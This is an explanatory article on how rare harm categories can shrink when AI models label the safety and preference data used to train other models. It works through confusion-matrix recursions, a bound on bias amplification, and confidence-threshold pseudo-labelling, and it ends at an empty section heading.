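# Majority-category drift when AI labels its own safety training data

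## How AI came to label safety data, and what drift means

Majority-category drift is a possible side effect of using AI models to label the data that train other AI models. A labelling model with low confidence about an unusual example may label it as a more common kind. If the next model is trained on those labels and then labels data itself, the rare kind may shrink further with each round. This matters particularly for safety work because some of the harms developers most want to catch are very rare, and AI models now do much of the labelling that people once did.

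It is an open question whether each round of labelling and retraining moves examples of rare harms or rare preferences into the common categories and, if so, whether the loss of these examples grows. The majority category differs from case to case. It can be safe content, as when a labeller marks a harmful message as harmless, or a common harm, as when a labeller files encouragement of self-harm under harassment. In preference data, it is whatever most people prefer.

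### Safety classifiers and preference labels

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether a prompt or an answer is harmful, and often what kind of harm it contains. Developers run one alongside a chatbot to block or reroute messages, and social media platforms run similar models on users' posts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe and names a category such as violence, suicide and self-harm, or copyright violation. The team trained it on more than 1.19 million labelled examples.

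A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt $X$, $Y^{(1)}$ or $Y^{(2)}$, a labeler judged better. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses $g(Y^{(1)}, Y^{(2)} \mid X)$ for the probability that humans pick the first answer and $\tilde{g}$ for the probability that an AI judge does. The AI's labels are biased wherever $\tilde{g} \neq g$. Developers fit a reward model (also called a preference model) to many preference labels, then train the assistant to give answers that score well on it.

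Preference labels can be hard ("the first answer wins") or soft ("0.6 to 0.4"). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) obtained soft labels from the probabilities a language model gave to the replies "1" and "2". A soft label can in principle preserve a minority view that a hard label erases, but a model's 0.4 measures its own uncertainty and may not match the share of people who disagree.

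### Why examples of rare harms are scarce

In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) drew random samples of OpenAI's production traffic and found that 96.57% were safe. Sexual content made up 1.49%, harassment 0.55%, self-harm 0.09%, and hateful content with threats 0.03%. Sexual content was therefore about fifty times as common as hateful content with threats. At 0.09%, a developer who wants a thousand examples of self-harm content has to go through about 1.1 million random messages.

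Later figures follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. On Facebook, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026 and violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%. Snap's *India* (2026) lists 133,544 enforcement actions, of which 88,443 concerned sexual content and 420 self-harm and suicide. Snap's figures cover only what the company acted on, so they omit harms its detectors miss.

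To find more examples of rare harms, OpenAI in 2022 let the newest version of its classifier choose which messages humans would label next. About two of every 2,000 randomly chosen messages were examples of self-harm, compared with about 37 of every 2,000 chosen by the classifier. Humans still assigned the labels, but they were unlikely to see a message that the classifier confidently scored as harmless unless it came from a separate stream of random samples.

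Training sets have the same imbalance. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 3.6% of the training pairs are harmful, and ordinary fine-tuning works poorly on them. Two of the remedies it compares resample the data until harmful pairs make up 20%. *DT-Guard* (2026) aims for a ratio of about 5.5 safe to 4 unsafe to 0.5 borderline, and also samples by type of risk so that common harms don't dominate. Rebalancing relies on the labels a dataset already has, so it cannot recover a self-harm message that a labeller has marked as safe.

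### Why developers turned to AI labels

The simplest reason to use AI labels is price. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers about 8.3 cents a label to mark anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments. Labels from GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. Classifiers trained on roughly 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels, costing $28, beat classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, costing $316. The advantage appeared only when the researchers split the task into two narrow questions, whether a comment refers to immigrants and whether it portrays them negatively. Preference labels cost more. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price at a dollar or more for a human label and under a cent for an AI label.

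Developers also used AI labels to work faster and to protect workers. In *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), OpenAI promised to cut the cycle of revising a content policy from months to hours, make labels more consistent, and spare moderators some of the strain of reading disturbing material. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wanted to change a model's objective without collecting new human labels each time, and to find oversight methods that would still work once models matched or exceeded people. They replaced human labels for harmlessness with an AI's judgements under about ten written principles. They conceded that this automates decisions further and may obscure them.

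The results were good enough for the practice to spread. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, human raters judged 88% of answers from a model trained on AI preferences to be harmless, against 76% for one trained on human preferences. The two models did equally well on summaries. Meta (2026) announced that AI would take over work from outside moderation vendors, including repetitive reviews of graphic content. These systems make enforcement decisions rather than training labels, but the dispute over their accuracy is relevant to both. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays Meta employees' complaints to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English. Meta answered that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average. Both claims can be true, since an average over all violations mostly reflects the common ones.

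People and models often divide the labeling. For the training data of *GLiGuard* (2026), humans labeled each example as safe or unsafe, and GPT-4.1 assigned each unsafe example to one of 14 kinds of harm. This saves a lot of money, but it leaves the AI to separate rare harms from common ones.

Lambert's book offers the rule of thumb that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI preference data have low noise and high bias. Several tired annotators err in different directions, so a majority vote cancels much of the error. A model that misreads a piece of slang as a joke will tend to misread it every time, so asking it again does not help. Drift occurs only when errors push labels in the same direction, as the model's do.

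### Three loops

Self-training starts with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool. A model trains on the labelled set, labels the examples in the pool it is most confident about, and adds those pseudo-labels to the training data. A new model then trains on everything. The next round starts with that model, the original labels, the pseudo-labels so far and the rest of the pool. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) explain in *Self-Training*, their survey of the method, that the selection is essential because a model that labelled the whole pool at once would produce a successor that performs just as it does. The standard algorithm never revises a pseudo-label once it has entered the training data, and the survey lists the "snowball effects" of cascading mistakes among the method's known problems.

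In distillation, a teacher model labels text, and a student model, usually smaller, learns to reproduce the teacher's labels or probabilities. OpenAI proposed this in 2023 to turn GPT-4's moderation judgements into a cheaper classifier. If the same teacher labels the next batch, the student's errors don't enter the new data. The process becomes a loop only when the student, or a model trained on the student's labels, becomes the next teacher.

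The third loop is AI feedback on preferences. The inputs are prompts, pairs of answers from the current assistant and, usually, written principles. A judge model picks the better answer in each pair, a preference model is trained on those picks, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly. The output is a new assistant, which can write the answer pairs for the next round and sometimes judge them too. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, the judge was the same model as the assistant at the start of training. Bai and colleagues still used human labels for helpfulness.

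### One hundred thousand messages

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 messages, of which 90,000 are safe, 9,000 are harassment and 1,000 encourage self-harm. Each category's true share (90%, 9% and 1%) is its *prevalence*. To know these shares, the platform needs a *gold set*, a reference collection of examples that people have labelled carefully. Suppose, unrealistically, that the gold set covers all 100,000 messages.

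An AI labeller now goes through the same messages. A *confusion matrix* shows, for each true category, how often its examples receive each label. The figures here are invented:

| True category | Labelled safe | Labelled harassment | Labelled self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (90,000) | 89,100 (99%) | 810 (0.9%) | 90 (0.1%) |
| Harassment (9,000) | 900 (10%) | 8,010 (89%) | 90 (1%) |
| Self-harm (1,000) | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) | 600 (60%) |
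| All labels | 90,200 | 9,020 | 780 |

*Recall* is the share of a category's true examples that receive its label. For self-harm it is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. *Precision* is the share of examples with a category's label that belong to that category, here 600 out of 780, or about 77%. When a category is rare, raising one tends to lower the other. A labeller that caught all 1,000 self-harm messages but wrongly flagged 1% of the other 99,000 would produce 990 false positives, and its precision would be about 50%.

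In the bottom row, safe content and harassment have almost exactly their true shares, although the labeller has missed four in ten of the self-harm messages. Its accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 97.7%. A classifier that missed every self-harm message but labelled everything else correctly would have a higher accuracy, 99%. When Markov and colleagues audited their human annotators, they found that accuracy could be arbitrarily high because true negatives were so abundant. They switched to checking each category separately, using ten examples that annotators had marked as harmful and ten to which the model gave a probability above 50%.

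Real gold sets are small, and their labels can be wrong. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about ten cases of self-harm, so missing one more of them would lower measured recall by about ten percentage points. Careful people also disagree about labels. When Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 comments from their gold set, the expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of them.

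### What can drift, and how fast

"Drift" can mean a change in the rare category's share of the labels. In the example, self-harm labels might fall from 780 per 100,000 messages to 500 over several rounds. It can also mean a change in recall, as when the labeller finds 400 of the 1,000 true cases where it once found 600. Recall can fall without changing the share. If false alarms rose from 180 to 380 over the same period, there would still be 780 self-harm labels, and anyone watching only the totals would miss the change. Drift can also mean that the examples themselves disappear, because a filter discards them or a model that writes new training data rarely produces any. A batch with 200 true cases instead of 1,000 is a serious loss even if recall on the old gold set has not changed.

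Share is the easiest of these to monitor but the least reliable. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected how people labelled the samples. It also says that AI tools will help measure prevalence from then on. If a platform's labeller and its measurement tool miss the same harmful content, a drop in recall can be mistaken for a drop in harm.

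When a category's share of the training data falls, the classifier's recall for that category can fall too. Qwen3Guard's developers found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in the training data made the classifier label some borderline cases safe instead of unsafe. (Their later description of the pipeline reverses the ratios, apparently by mistake.) They observed this one step in the feared process within a single round.

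Errors can repeat without growing. If a fixed teacher with 60% recall labels a fresh 100,000 messages each round, it misses 400 self-harm cases every time. The missed cases pile up, 4,000 of them after ten rounds, but the tenth round is no worse than the first. Suppose instead that each model learns from its predecessor's labels and keeps only nine tenths of its recall. Then recall goes from 60% to 54% to 49%, and by the tenth round it is 23%. The first round looks identical in both cases. (Retraining can also improve matters, if the new model smooths out its predecessor's random slips.)

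Telling these cases apart takes at least two rounds, a gold set that stays the same, and a labeller that has learned from the earlier labels. Hakimi and colleagues retrained classifiers over ten rounds, adding 50 labelled comments each time, but the labels existed before the first round began. Because the labeller never learned from earlier labels, the experiment could measure a constant labelling error but could not produce a growing one.

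## When labelling errors grow from round to round

Labelling errors accumulate when each model learns its predecessor's labels, mistakes included, and then adds its own mistakes. If the new mistakes occur at the same rates every round, a single confusion matrix describes each round, and multiplying by it once per round predicts what happens to a rare category.

### Multiplying by the confusion matrix

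Write $p_t(i)$ for the share of messages that carry label $i$ after round $t$, and $C_{ij}$ for the rate at which a labeller turns examples of category $i$ into label $j$. The shares after the next round are

$$p_{t+1}(j) = \sum_i p_t(i)\,C_{ij}$$

In words: split each category's current share according to its row of the confusion matrix, then add up what lands in each column.

The invented labeller from the earlier example turned 1,000 self-harm messages into 780 self-harm labels. Suppose the next model takes those labels as the truth and errs at the same rates. It keeps 60% of the 780, which is 468, and wrongly adds about 90 messages labelled safe and 90 labelled harassment, for a total of 648. The next round gives 569, and the count levels off at about 435, a little under half of the true number. Meanwhile, the safe share rises from 90% to 91.3%, a change nobody would notice.

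Two categories, self-harm and everything else, are enough to see why it levels off. Let $s_t$ be the self-harm share, $u$ the miss rate (the share of self-harm cases that the labeller puts elsewhere) and $v$ the false-alarm rate (the share of other messages that it labels self-harm). Then

$$s_{t+1} = (1-u)\,s_t + v\,(1-s_t)$$

If each round of labelling misses 30% of the rare category and raises no false alarms, a true share of 1% falls to 0.7% after one round, 0.49% after two and 0.17% after five. The share approaches zero because no round adds examples back to the category.

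Real labellers raise false alarms, and even a low rate has a large effect because there are 99 other messages for each self-harm message. If the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of those other messages, the self-harm share falls more slowly and settles near 0.33%. If it wrongly flags 0.5%, the share rises to about 1.6%.

The resting point is where misses and false alarms balance, $u s = v(1-s)$, which gives

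$$s^* = \frac{v}{u+v}$$

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, derived the same formula for a chain of people who each learn one of two languages from the previous learner. They also show that the distance from the resting point is multiplied by $1-u-v$ each round. With a 30% miss rate, this factor is roughly 0.7, so most of the movement happens in the first five or six rounds.

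The rare category shrinks in a given round only if the number of misses exceeds the number of false alarms, whatever their rates. At a true share of 1%, a 30% miss rate loses 300 messages in 100,000, and a false-alarm rate of just 0.3% adds about as many back. Drift towards the majority is therefore not automatic, and an over-cautious labeller makes the rare category grow.

But a steady or rising share is less reassuring than it sounds. The table shows the same three labellers over five rounds, starting from correct human labels and assuming that new errors fall at random on right and wrong labels alike.

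| False-alarm rate | Share after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 5 | Long run | Recall after round 5 | Precision after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70% | 0.49% | 0.17% | 0 | 17% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.80% | 0.66% | 0.44% | 0.33% | 17% | 38% |
| 0.5% | 1.20% | 1.33% | 1.54% | 1.64% | 18% | 11% |

Recall collapses in all three rows. In the bottom row, the platform ends up with 50% more self-harm labels than it started with, and nearly nine in ten of them are wrong. The share of messages labelled self-harm settles at a level that depends only on the two error rates, not on the starting share, which means the labels end up carrying no information about the messages.

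### What has to be true for errors to compound

The recursion assumes that each model reproduces the previous model's labels and then adds new errors at the same rate. If either assumption fails, the error rate stays the same. The fixed teacher described earlier violates the first assumption, so its misses recur every round without compounding.

There is decent evidence that models learn their predecessors' mistakes. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, describe an image classifier trained on data in which 30% of the dogs were labelled "cat". After training until it fitted every label, the network classified roughly 30% of new dogs as cats, and its behaviour on the other classes did not change. For text, *Neighborhood-Regularized Self-Training for Learning with Few Labels* (2023) reports that performance fluctuates between rounds of self-training, and attributes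 this to student models easily overfitting the label noise from the previous round.

Starting each round from a clean copy of the original model doesn't help either, because the training data carries the errors into the next round. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, restarted from the same base model in each of ten rounds of training on generated text, and rare linguistic forms still disappeared first.

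In the dog example, however, the network copied the 30% error without enlarging it. If its labels trained a third network just as faithfully, that network would also mislabel about 30% of dogs, so the error would not grow. The same holds for a labeller with a stable blind spot, such as one that misses every self-harm message written in a certain slang. Its successor inherits the blind spot, but the error on those messages can't grow because the first labeller already missed all of them.

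Labelling errors therefore compound only if every round introduces new error. One source of new error is the common practice of giving each example its most probable label. The constant error rates in the recursion may also be optimistic for a small category, since a model trained on fewer self-harm examples will probably miss a larger share of them.

### The most probable label and the sampled label

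Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate this with photographs of female healthcare workers. The pictures don't show whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor, but the training data contain twice as many nurses as doctors. A classifier that has learned this ratio perfectly gives each new picture a two-thirds chance of "nurse". If it then outputs the most probable label, it labels every picture "nurse", and the "doctor" label disappears from the new data after a single round. If it instead draws each label at random in proportion to the probabilities, it labels about two thirds of the pictures "nurse", which keeps the old ratio.

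The classifier assigns the same, correct probabilities in both cases. All the damage comes from converting those probabilities into labels. Similarly, if 30% of a set of short, ambiguous messages were sincere expressions of suicidal intent and 70% were jokes, most-probable labelling would mark all of them harmless.

A developer who tunes for accuracy will choose the most probable label, even though this removes the "doctor" label from the healthcare photographs, because it is right more often. On those photographs it is right two times in three, while sampling is right only five times in nine (when the draw and the truth are both "nurse", or both "doctor"). Sampling also preserves only the totals. Of 1,000 ambiguous messages it would label about 300 sincere, but because it picks them at random, only about 90 of those would be sincere. Sampling therefore keeps the category in the training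 data but gets much of its content wrong, which is of little help to a classifier that has to recognise individual messages.

Sampling also helps less over many rounds than the nurse example suggests. Griffiths and Kalish studied chains of learners, each taught by the one before. They compared learners who draw a hypothesis in proportion to its probability with learners who pick the most probable one. When learners draw, the chain converges to their *prior*, the leanings they had before they saw any data, whatever the first learner was taught. This happens because every learner applies the prior again, while the original data enter only once.

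Their two-language example shows how much the rules can differ in their effects. Suppose learners initially give the common language a probability of 95%, and one response in ten is a slip. A learner who observes a single response that fits only the rare language should still give the common language a probability of 68%. The rare language dies out in one generation if everyone picks the more probable language, but survives at 5%, its share under the prior, if everyone samples in proportion to the probabilities. That is fine if the prior matches the world, but a labelling model whose pretraining gave it a prior that threats are nearly always jokes would drift towards that prior under sampling.

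Setting a language model to sample does not guarantee that its choices vary. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) showed models the result of ten coin flips, asked them to predict the number of heads in 100, and used each answer to generate the next ten flips. They ran every model at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves its probabilities unaltered. A model whose answers follow a prior should end up with the same distribution wherever the chain starts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B did. GPT-4o-mini behaved almost deterministically, scaling up whatever proportion it had just seen, so its end state depended on the starting value. When the question was about life expectancy, all the models reached the same distribution from different starting values. These are old models and two toy tasks, but the results are reason enough to check a labeller's actual choices before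 relying on sampling to protect a rare category.

### A ceiling on the growth

Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on how far such a loop can drift when people keep contributing labels. Their setup starts with $n_0$ human-labelled examples. In each round, they add $m$ new human-labelled examples and $k$ examples labelled by the current model to the existing data, then train a new model on all of it. They ask how far an average property of the model's predictions, such as the share that are "nurse", gets from its value in the human labels.

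The crucial quantity is the *calibration error* $\delta$. Train a model on some set of labels and compare the share of "nurse" among its predictions with the share among the labels it learned from. The calibration error is an upper limit on the expected gap, and it has to hold however the inputs were labelled. The sampling model above has an error near zero. The most-probable model turns 67% nurses into 100%, so its error is at least 33 percentage points. The theorem is that in every round, however many there are,

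$$\text{bias amplification} \;\le\; \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The loop can multiply the calibration error by at most one divided by the share of labels that come from humans in each round. That limit is two when humans supply 50% of the labels and five when they supply 20%. If they supply none, there is no limit.

The proof is short. Let $b_t$ be the gap between the training data in round $t$ and the human value, and $n_t$ the number of examples. The training data have three parts. The old data carry the old gap, $b_{t-1}$. The new human labels carry no gap. The new model labels carry at most the old gap plus whatever the model added, $b_{t-1}+\delta$. Weighting each part by its size gives

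$$b_t \;\le\; \frac{n_t-m}{n_t}\,b_{t-1} + \frac{k}{n_t}\,\delta$$

Suppose the old gap was no more than $\frac{k}{m}\delta$. At that limit, the human labels remove $\frac{k}{n_t}\delta$, exactly as much as the model labels add, so the new gap is also no more than $\frac{k}{m}\delta$. Since the gap starts at zero, it never exceeds that level. The model trained on these data can add another $\delta$ of its own, for a total of $\frac{k}{m}\delta+\delta = \frac{m+k}{m}\delta$.

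The argument holds only if the inputs come from the same distribution throughout and the calibration error does not grow with the dataset. Both assumptions are reasonable for tagging photographs, but the first is doubtful for harmful messages, because the people who write them change their wording to get past filters.

### Three experiments with very different outcomes

Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on image classification, labelling the people in photographs, and text generation. None of these experiments used a safety classifier that labels its own training data, but they show how much the outcome depends on the calibration error.

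For image classification, they used synthetic pictures in ten classes and made half of them dogs, nine times as many as any other class. They started with 50,000 images and added 5,000 per round for 90 rounds. The share of images the model labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points when 80% of the new labels came from the model, and by 0.3 when 50% did. Accuracy improved by 1.6% and 2.4% respectively, because the dataset was growing. When they held the training set at its original size, so that the calibration error could not shrink with more data, the dog share grew more.

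The loop was so stable even though an image classifier outputs the most probable class. Taori and Hashimoto's explanation is the same as for the mislabelled dogs. A network that has fitted every training label reproduces the mixture of labels it saw among images it cannot tell apart, so it behaves like a sampler without sampling.

The results were much worse for the photographs of people. The model had to label the activity and who was performing it, and the researchers looked at activities for which 60–80% of the labels were female, about 70% on average. The first model, trained only on human labels, already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when models supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when they supplied 50%. In activities that skewed male, the model increasingly predicted "male".

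Most of that distortion, 20 of the 25 to 27 points, was there before the loop began. But the loop still seriously reduced the minority's share. Male labels had already fallen from 30% in the data to 10% in the first model, and the loop cut them to 3–5%, even though half of each new batch came from people. The theorem could not rule this out, because with a calibration error of 20 points its ceiling soon passes 100%.

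In the text experiment, the small language model GPT-2 completed sentences, some of them toxic, and 80% of each round's new training examples were its own completions. The researchers compared nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the more probable options, with beam search, which looks for the most probable completion overall. About 23% of the human-written text was toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's output. After 13 rounds, the toxic share of output was still 14.5% under sampling but had fallen to 11.5% under beam search. A cruder measure of repetitiveness, the average number of quotation marks in a completion, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 under sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 under beam search. The beam search increase exceeded the theoretical ceiling. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to beam search having no calibration guarantee. They had estimated the calibration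 error from the first model alone, which can set the ceiling too low.

They then tested their explanation by deliberately overfitting the model, training it for five times as many passes so that it would imitate its training data closely. Quotation marks under beam search dropped from 5.7 to 0.8. This is fairly convincing evidence for their explanation, but overfitting is an unattractive practical fix. The model became far worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of the five-word sequences in its output were copied verbatim from the training data, up from 11%.

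The toxicity result is the closest of the three to the worry about safety data, because the minority category shrank when the model generated the most probable text and stayed stable when it sampled. But GPT-2 was writing examples in that experiment, and a labeller that judges existing messages could behave differently. Text generation also has its own problem, which is that rare content can disappear by chance even with perfect calibration.

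### How much a share of human labels helps

The ceiling is measured in percentage points, so it is a weak guarantee for rare categories. If a labeller misses 30% of a category with a 1% share, its calibration error is 0.3 points, based on the first round. With 10% human labels per round, the theorem's ceiling is ten times that, or 3 points, which is more than the category's entire share.

The recursion gives a sharper answer. Let a fraction $h$ of each round's training data be randomly chosen messages with correct human labels, and let the previous model label the rest, with a 30% miss rate and no false alarms. The self-harm share of the training data follows

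$$s_{t+1} = h \cdot 1\% + (1-h)\cdot 0.7\,s_t \qquad\text{and settles at}\qquad s^* = \frac{h\cdot 1\%}{1-0.7\,(1-h)}$$

With 10% human labels, the self-harm share of the training data settles at about 0.27%, and with 50%, at about 0.77%. Keeping the old data, as Taori and Hashimoto do, makes the shares settle more slowly but at the same values. The model trained on these data labels self-harm 30% less often than it appears in them, so its own labels would contain 0.19% and 0.54% self-harm.

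A small supply of human labels therefore stops the category from vanishing but does not restore its true share. Keeping the category close to that share, at 0.9% of the training data, would take human labels for 73% of every batch.

Mixing human labels in with the model's labels only dilutes the model's errors. Developers can also use the human labels to estimate and correct those errors. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) does this, using a small set of clean labels to correct all the others.

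### When the weights shrink and the threshold stays put

Unequal classes can also go wrong through a detail of the training procedure that has nothing to do with ambiguous examples. Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, analysed the simplest case in which it happens. The data form two round clouds of points, one larger than the other. A linear classifier computes a score

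$$f(x) = w\cdot x + B$$

and assigns a point to the smaller class if the score is above zero. The weights $w$ set the direction in which the classifier looks for a difference and how strongly the score responds to it. The bias term $B$ shifts every score by the same amount. (This "bias" is just a number in the formula and has nothing to do with prejudice or biased labels.)

The first model trains on true labels. In each later round, the current model pseudo-labels a fresh batch of points, and a new model trains only on that batch. As usual, training minimises the mismatch with the labels plus a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, that discourages large weights. The penalty does not apply to $B$.

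With soft pseudo-labels and enough data, the new model could copy its predecessor perfectly, so it changes only because of the penalty. Over many small steps, the penalty helps by turning the weights towards the line that joins the centres of the two clouds, which is the best possible direction. But it also does harm, because it shrinks the weights every round while nothing shrinks the bias term.

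An invented example shows why that hurts the smaller class. Suppose the smaller class lies around $x=1$ and the larger class around $x=-1$. With $w=2$ and $B=-1$, the score crosses zero at $x=0.5$, and the classifier identifies most of the smaller class. If the weight shrinks to 0.5 while $B$ stays the same, the crossing point moves to $x=2$, beyond nearly all of the smaller class. If the weight shrinks further, the classifier assigns every point to the larger class, even though the weight still has the correct sign.

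For one standard loss function Takahashi obtained an exact solution in the limit of very small steps. If the smaller class makes up a fraction $\rho$ of the data, the weights fade to zero and the bias term moves from its initial value $B_0$ to

$$B_\infty = B_0 - (1-2\rho)\,m_0$$

where $m_0$ measures how well the first model's weights line up with the two centres. With equal classes the bias term does not move. With a smaller class of 20% it moves by $0.6\,m_0$ in the direction of the larger class, on top of the trouble caused by the shrinking weights. A developer can avoid the worst by making the penalty tiny, but then the weights turn so slowly that they don't reach the best direction even after hundreds of rounds.

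Takahashi proposes two repairs. The first gradually hardens the pseudo-labels. Before converting its score to a probability, the labeller multiplies it by a factor that starts near 1 and grows with each round. A score that gives a label of 0.60 when the factor is 1 gives 0.88 when the factor is 5. More extreme labels produce larger weights, which offsets the shrinkage. The second repair freezes the bias term at the value the first model learned from true labels. With both repairs, self-training came close to a classifier trained on the same amount of correctly labelled data, even when the smaller class was only 20% of the data. Without them, a gap remained even when the smaller class was 49.5%, and more rounds did not close it.

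Gradual hardening addresses a different failure from Taori and Hashimoto's advice, though the two seem to conflict because a hard label is a most-probable label. Hard labels erase a minority among examples that the model cannot tell apart, whereas soft labels let the weights shrink in Takahashi's model. Gradual hardening is a compromise that keeps the labels soft while the classifier is still learning its direction and hardens them only later.

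It is unclear how much of this carries over to a large safety classifier. Takahashi's derivation uses a method from statistical physics that is not mathematically rigorous, although simulations agreed with it well. The classifier is linear, and 20% is far above the 0.09% of OpenAI's traffic that concerned self-harm. Freezing the bias term also depends on the first model's bias term being good, which takes enough human-labelled examples of the rare class. Even with unequal classes and no repairs, well-tuned self-training beat the model trained on the original labelled data alone, though it gained much less from the extra data than it would have from true labels.

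## Confident pseudo-labels and the loss of rare classes

Multiplying by a confusion matrix assumes that every label a model produces goes into the next training set, but self-training usually keeps only the most confident ones. This removes many wrong labels, but it can also remove most of a rare class, even when every remaining label is correct.

Most of the evidence comes from image classification, where researchers can hide known labels and count the errors in the pseudo-labels. Much of it dates from 2020 to 2022, and the models were far smaller than today's.

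### How FixMatch decides which labels to keep

The best-known recipe is *FixMatch*, by Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), which later work still uses as a baseline. Each training step takes 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones. For every unlabelled image, FixMatch does the following:

1. It makes a lightly altered copy, flipped or shifted a little, and computes the model's probability for each class.
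2. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, it takes that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise it ignores the image for this step.
3. It distorts the same image heavily and trains the model to give the distorted version that pseudo-label.

The loss on the unlabelled images is

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{b=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big(\max q_b \ge \tau\big)\; H\big(\hat q_b,\; p_b\big)$$

Here $M$ is 448, $q_b$ and $p_b$ hold the probabilities for the lightly altered and distorted copies, $\hat q_b$ is the pseudo-label, and $H$ is the usual penalty for a mismatch. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the top probability in $q_b$ reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so an image below the threshold has no effect on the model.

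Standard self-training never revises a pseudo-label, whereas FixMatch makes new ones at every step. One run is therefore more like a million tiny rounds than a handful of big ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten equal classes, it reached 94.9% accuracy with 250 labelled images and 88.6% with just 40. (Text needs more care in the third step. A distorted photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a reworded threat may no longer be a threat.)

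The threshold can exclude most examples of a rare class. Suppose the classifier on the earlier platform, with 9,000 harassment messages and 1,000 that encourage self-harm, was trained on many examples of harassment and very few of self-harm. It gives 6,000 of the harassment messages a probability of at least 0.95, but only 50 of the self-harm messages. All 6,050 labels are correct, yet harassment outnumbers self-harm by 120 to 1 in the new training data, when the true ratio is 9 to 1. If the classifier also confidently labels 100 self-harm messages as harassment, the precision of the harassment label is still above 98%, so a spot check of that label would probably miss the problem.

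Sohn and colleagues noted that few predictions pass the threshold early in training and more do later, which they thought might give the model a natural curriculum. This works if the hard examples eventually pass. Amini and colleagues warn that a very high threshold relies too heavily on the model's confidence, which a small labelled sample can bias. Rare classes have the fewest labelled examples, so this bias may affect them most.

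### Low recall with high precision

In *CReST*, Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021) measured the damage on a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images in the largest class and 50 in the smallest. They kept the labels of only 10% of the images, which left about five labelled examples of the smallest class. On a test set with equal numbers of every class, FixMatch correctly identified 98.5% and 99.7% of the images in the two largest classes, but only 8.4% of those in the smallest. Its precision on the two smallest classes, however, was 97.7% and 98.3%.

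The model recognised 84 of the 1,000 test images in the smallest class and gave that label to only about two images from other classes. It mislabelled the remaining 916, mostly as larger classes, which lowered those classes' precision. Three other methods of learning from unlabelled images produced the same pattern. *Gradient-based Sampling for Class Imbalanced Semi-supervised Object Detection* (2024) reports it for models that locate objects in pictures, where a fixed threshold left minority classes with fairly high precision and extremely low recall.

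Repair is possible because the model, though it uses the rare label too seldom, is nearly always right when it does. A developer can therefore add all the examples with that label to the training data at little risk, which gives the next model more examples of the rare class to learn from. If precision had been low too, the same step would have filled the rare class with wrong examples.

The precision probably does not carry over to rare harms, because precision depends on prevalence. Two false alarms among 9,000 other images is a rate of about 0.02%. Suppose the same rates held for a million messages, of which 0.09% concerned self-harm, the share OpenAI found in its traffic in 2022. The model would find about 76 of the 900 true cases and raise about 220 false alarms, so its precision would be around 25%. Developers should check precision at the real prevalence before they trust a label for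 a rare class.

### Uneven labels from balanced data

A model can assign too few examples to some classes even when the data contain equal numbers of each. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, ran FixMatch on the balanced CIFAR-10 dataset with four labelled images per class. The pseudo-labels were very uneven early in training and remained uneven. They also found that CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions, put more than 3,500 images from the balanced ImageNet collection into a single class, about three times as many as belonged there.

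They attribute much of this to similarity between classes. FixMatch often labelled ships as planes, and the classes that CLIP assigned least often tended to closely resemble other classes. Raising the confidence threshold could make the labels even more uneven. If the same holds for categories of harm, collecting equal numbers of examples would not be enough to keep a category from being under-labelled when it closely resembles another. Encouragement of self-harm, for example, can resemble harassment.

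One of their experiments, which used no human labels, is fairly close to what happens when an AI labels data for another AI. CLIP labelled the images it was at least 95% confident about. A new model then trained on those labels and, using FixMatch, on its own labels for the remaining images. It classified 55.7% of test images correctly, which was worse than CLIP's own 59.6%. When they corrected the pseudo-labels for overused classes, the new model reached 68.3%.

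### Who gains from pseudo-labels

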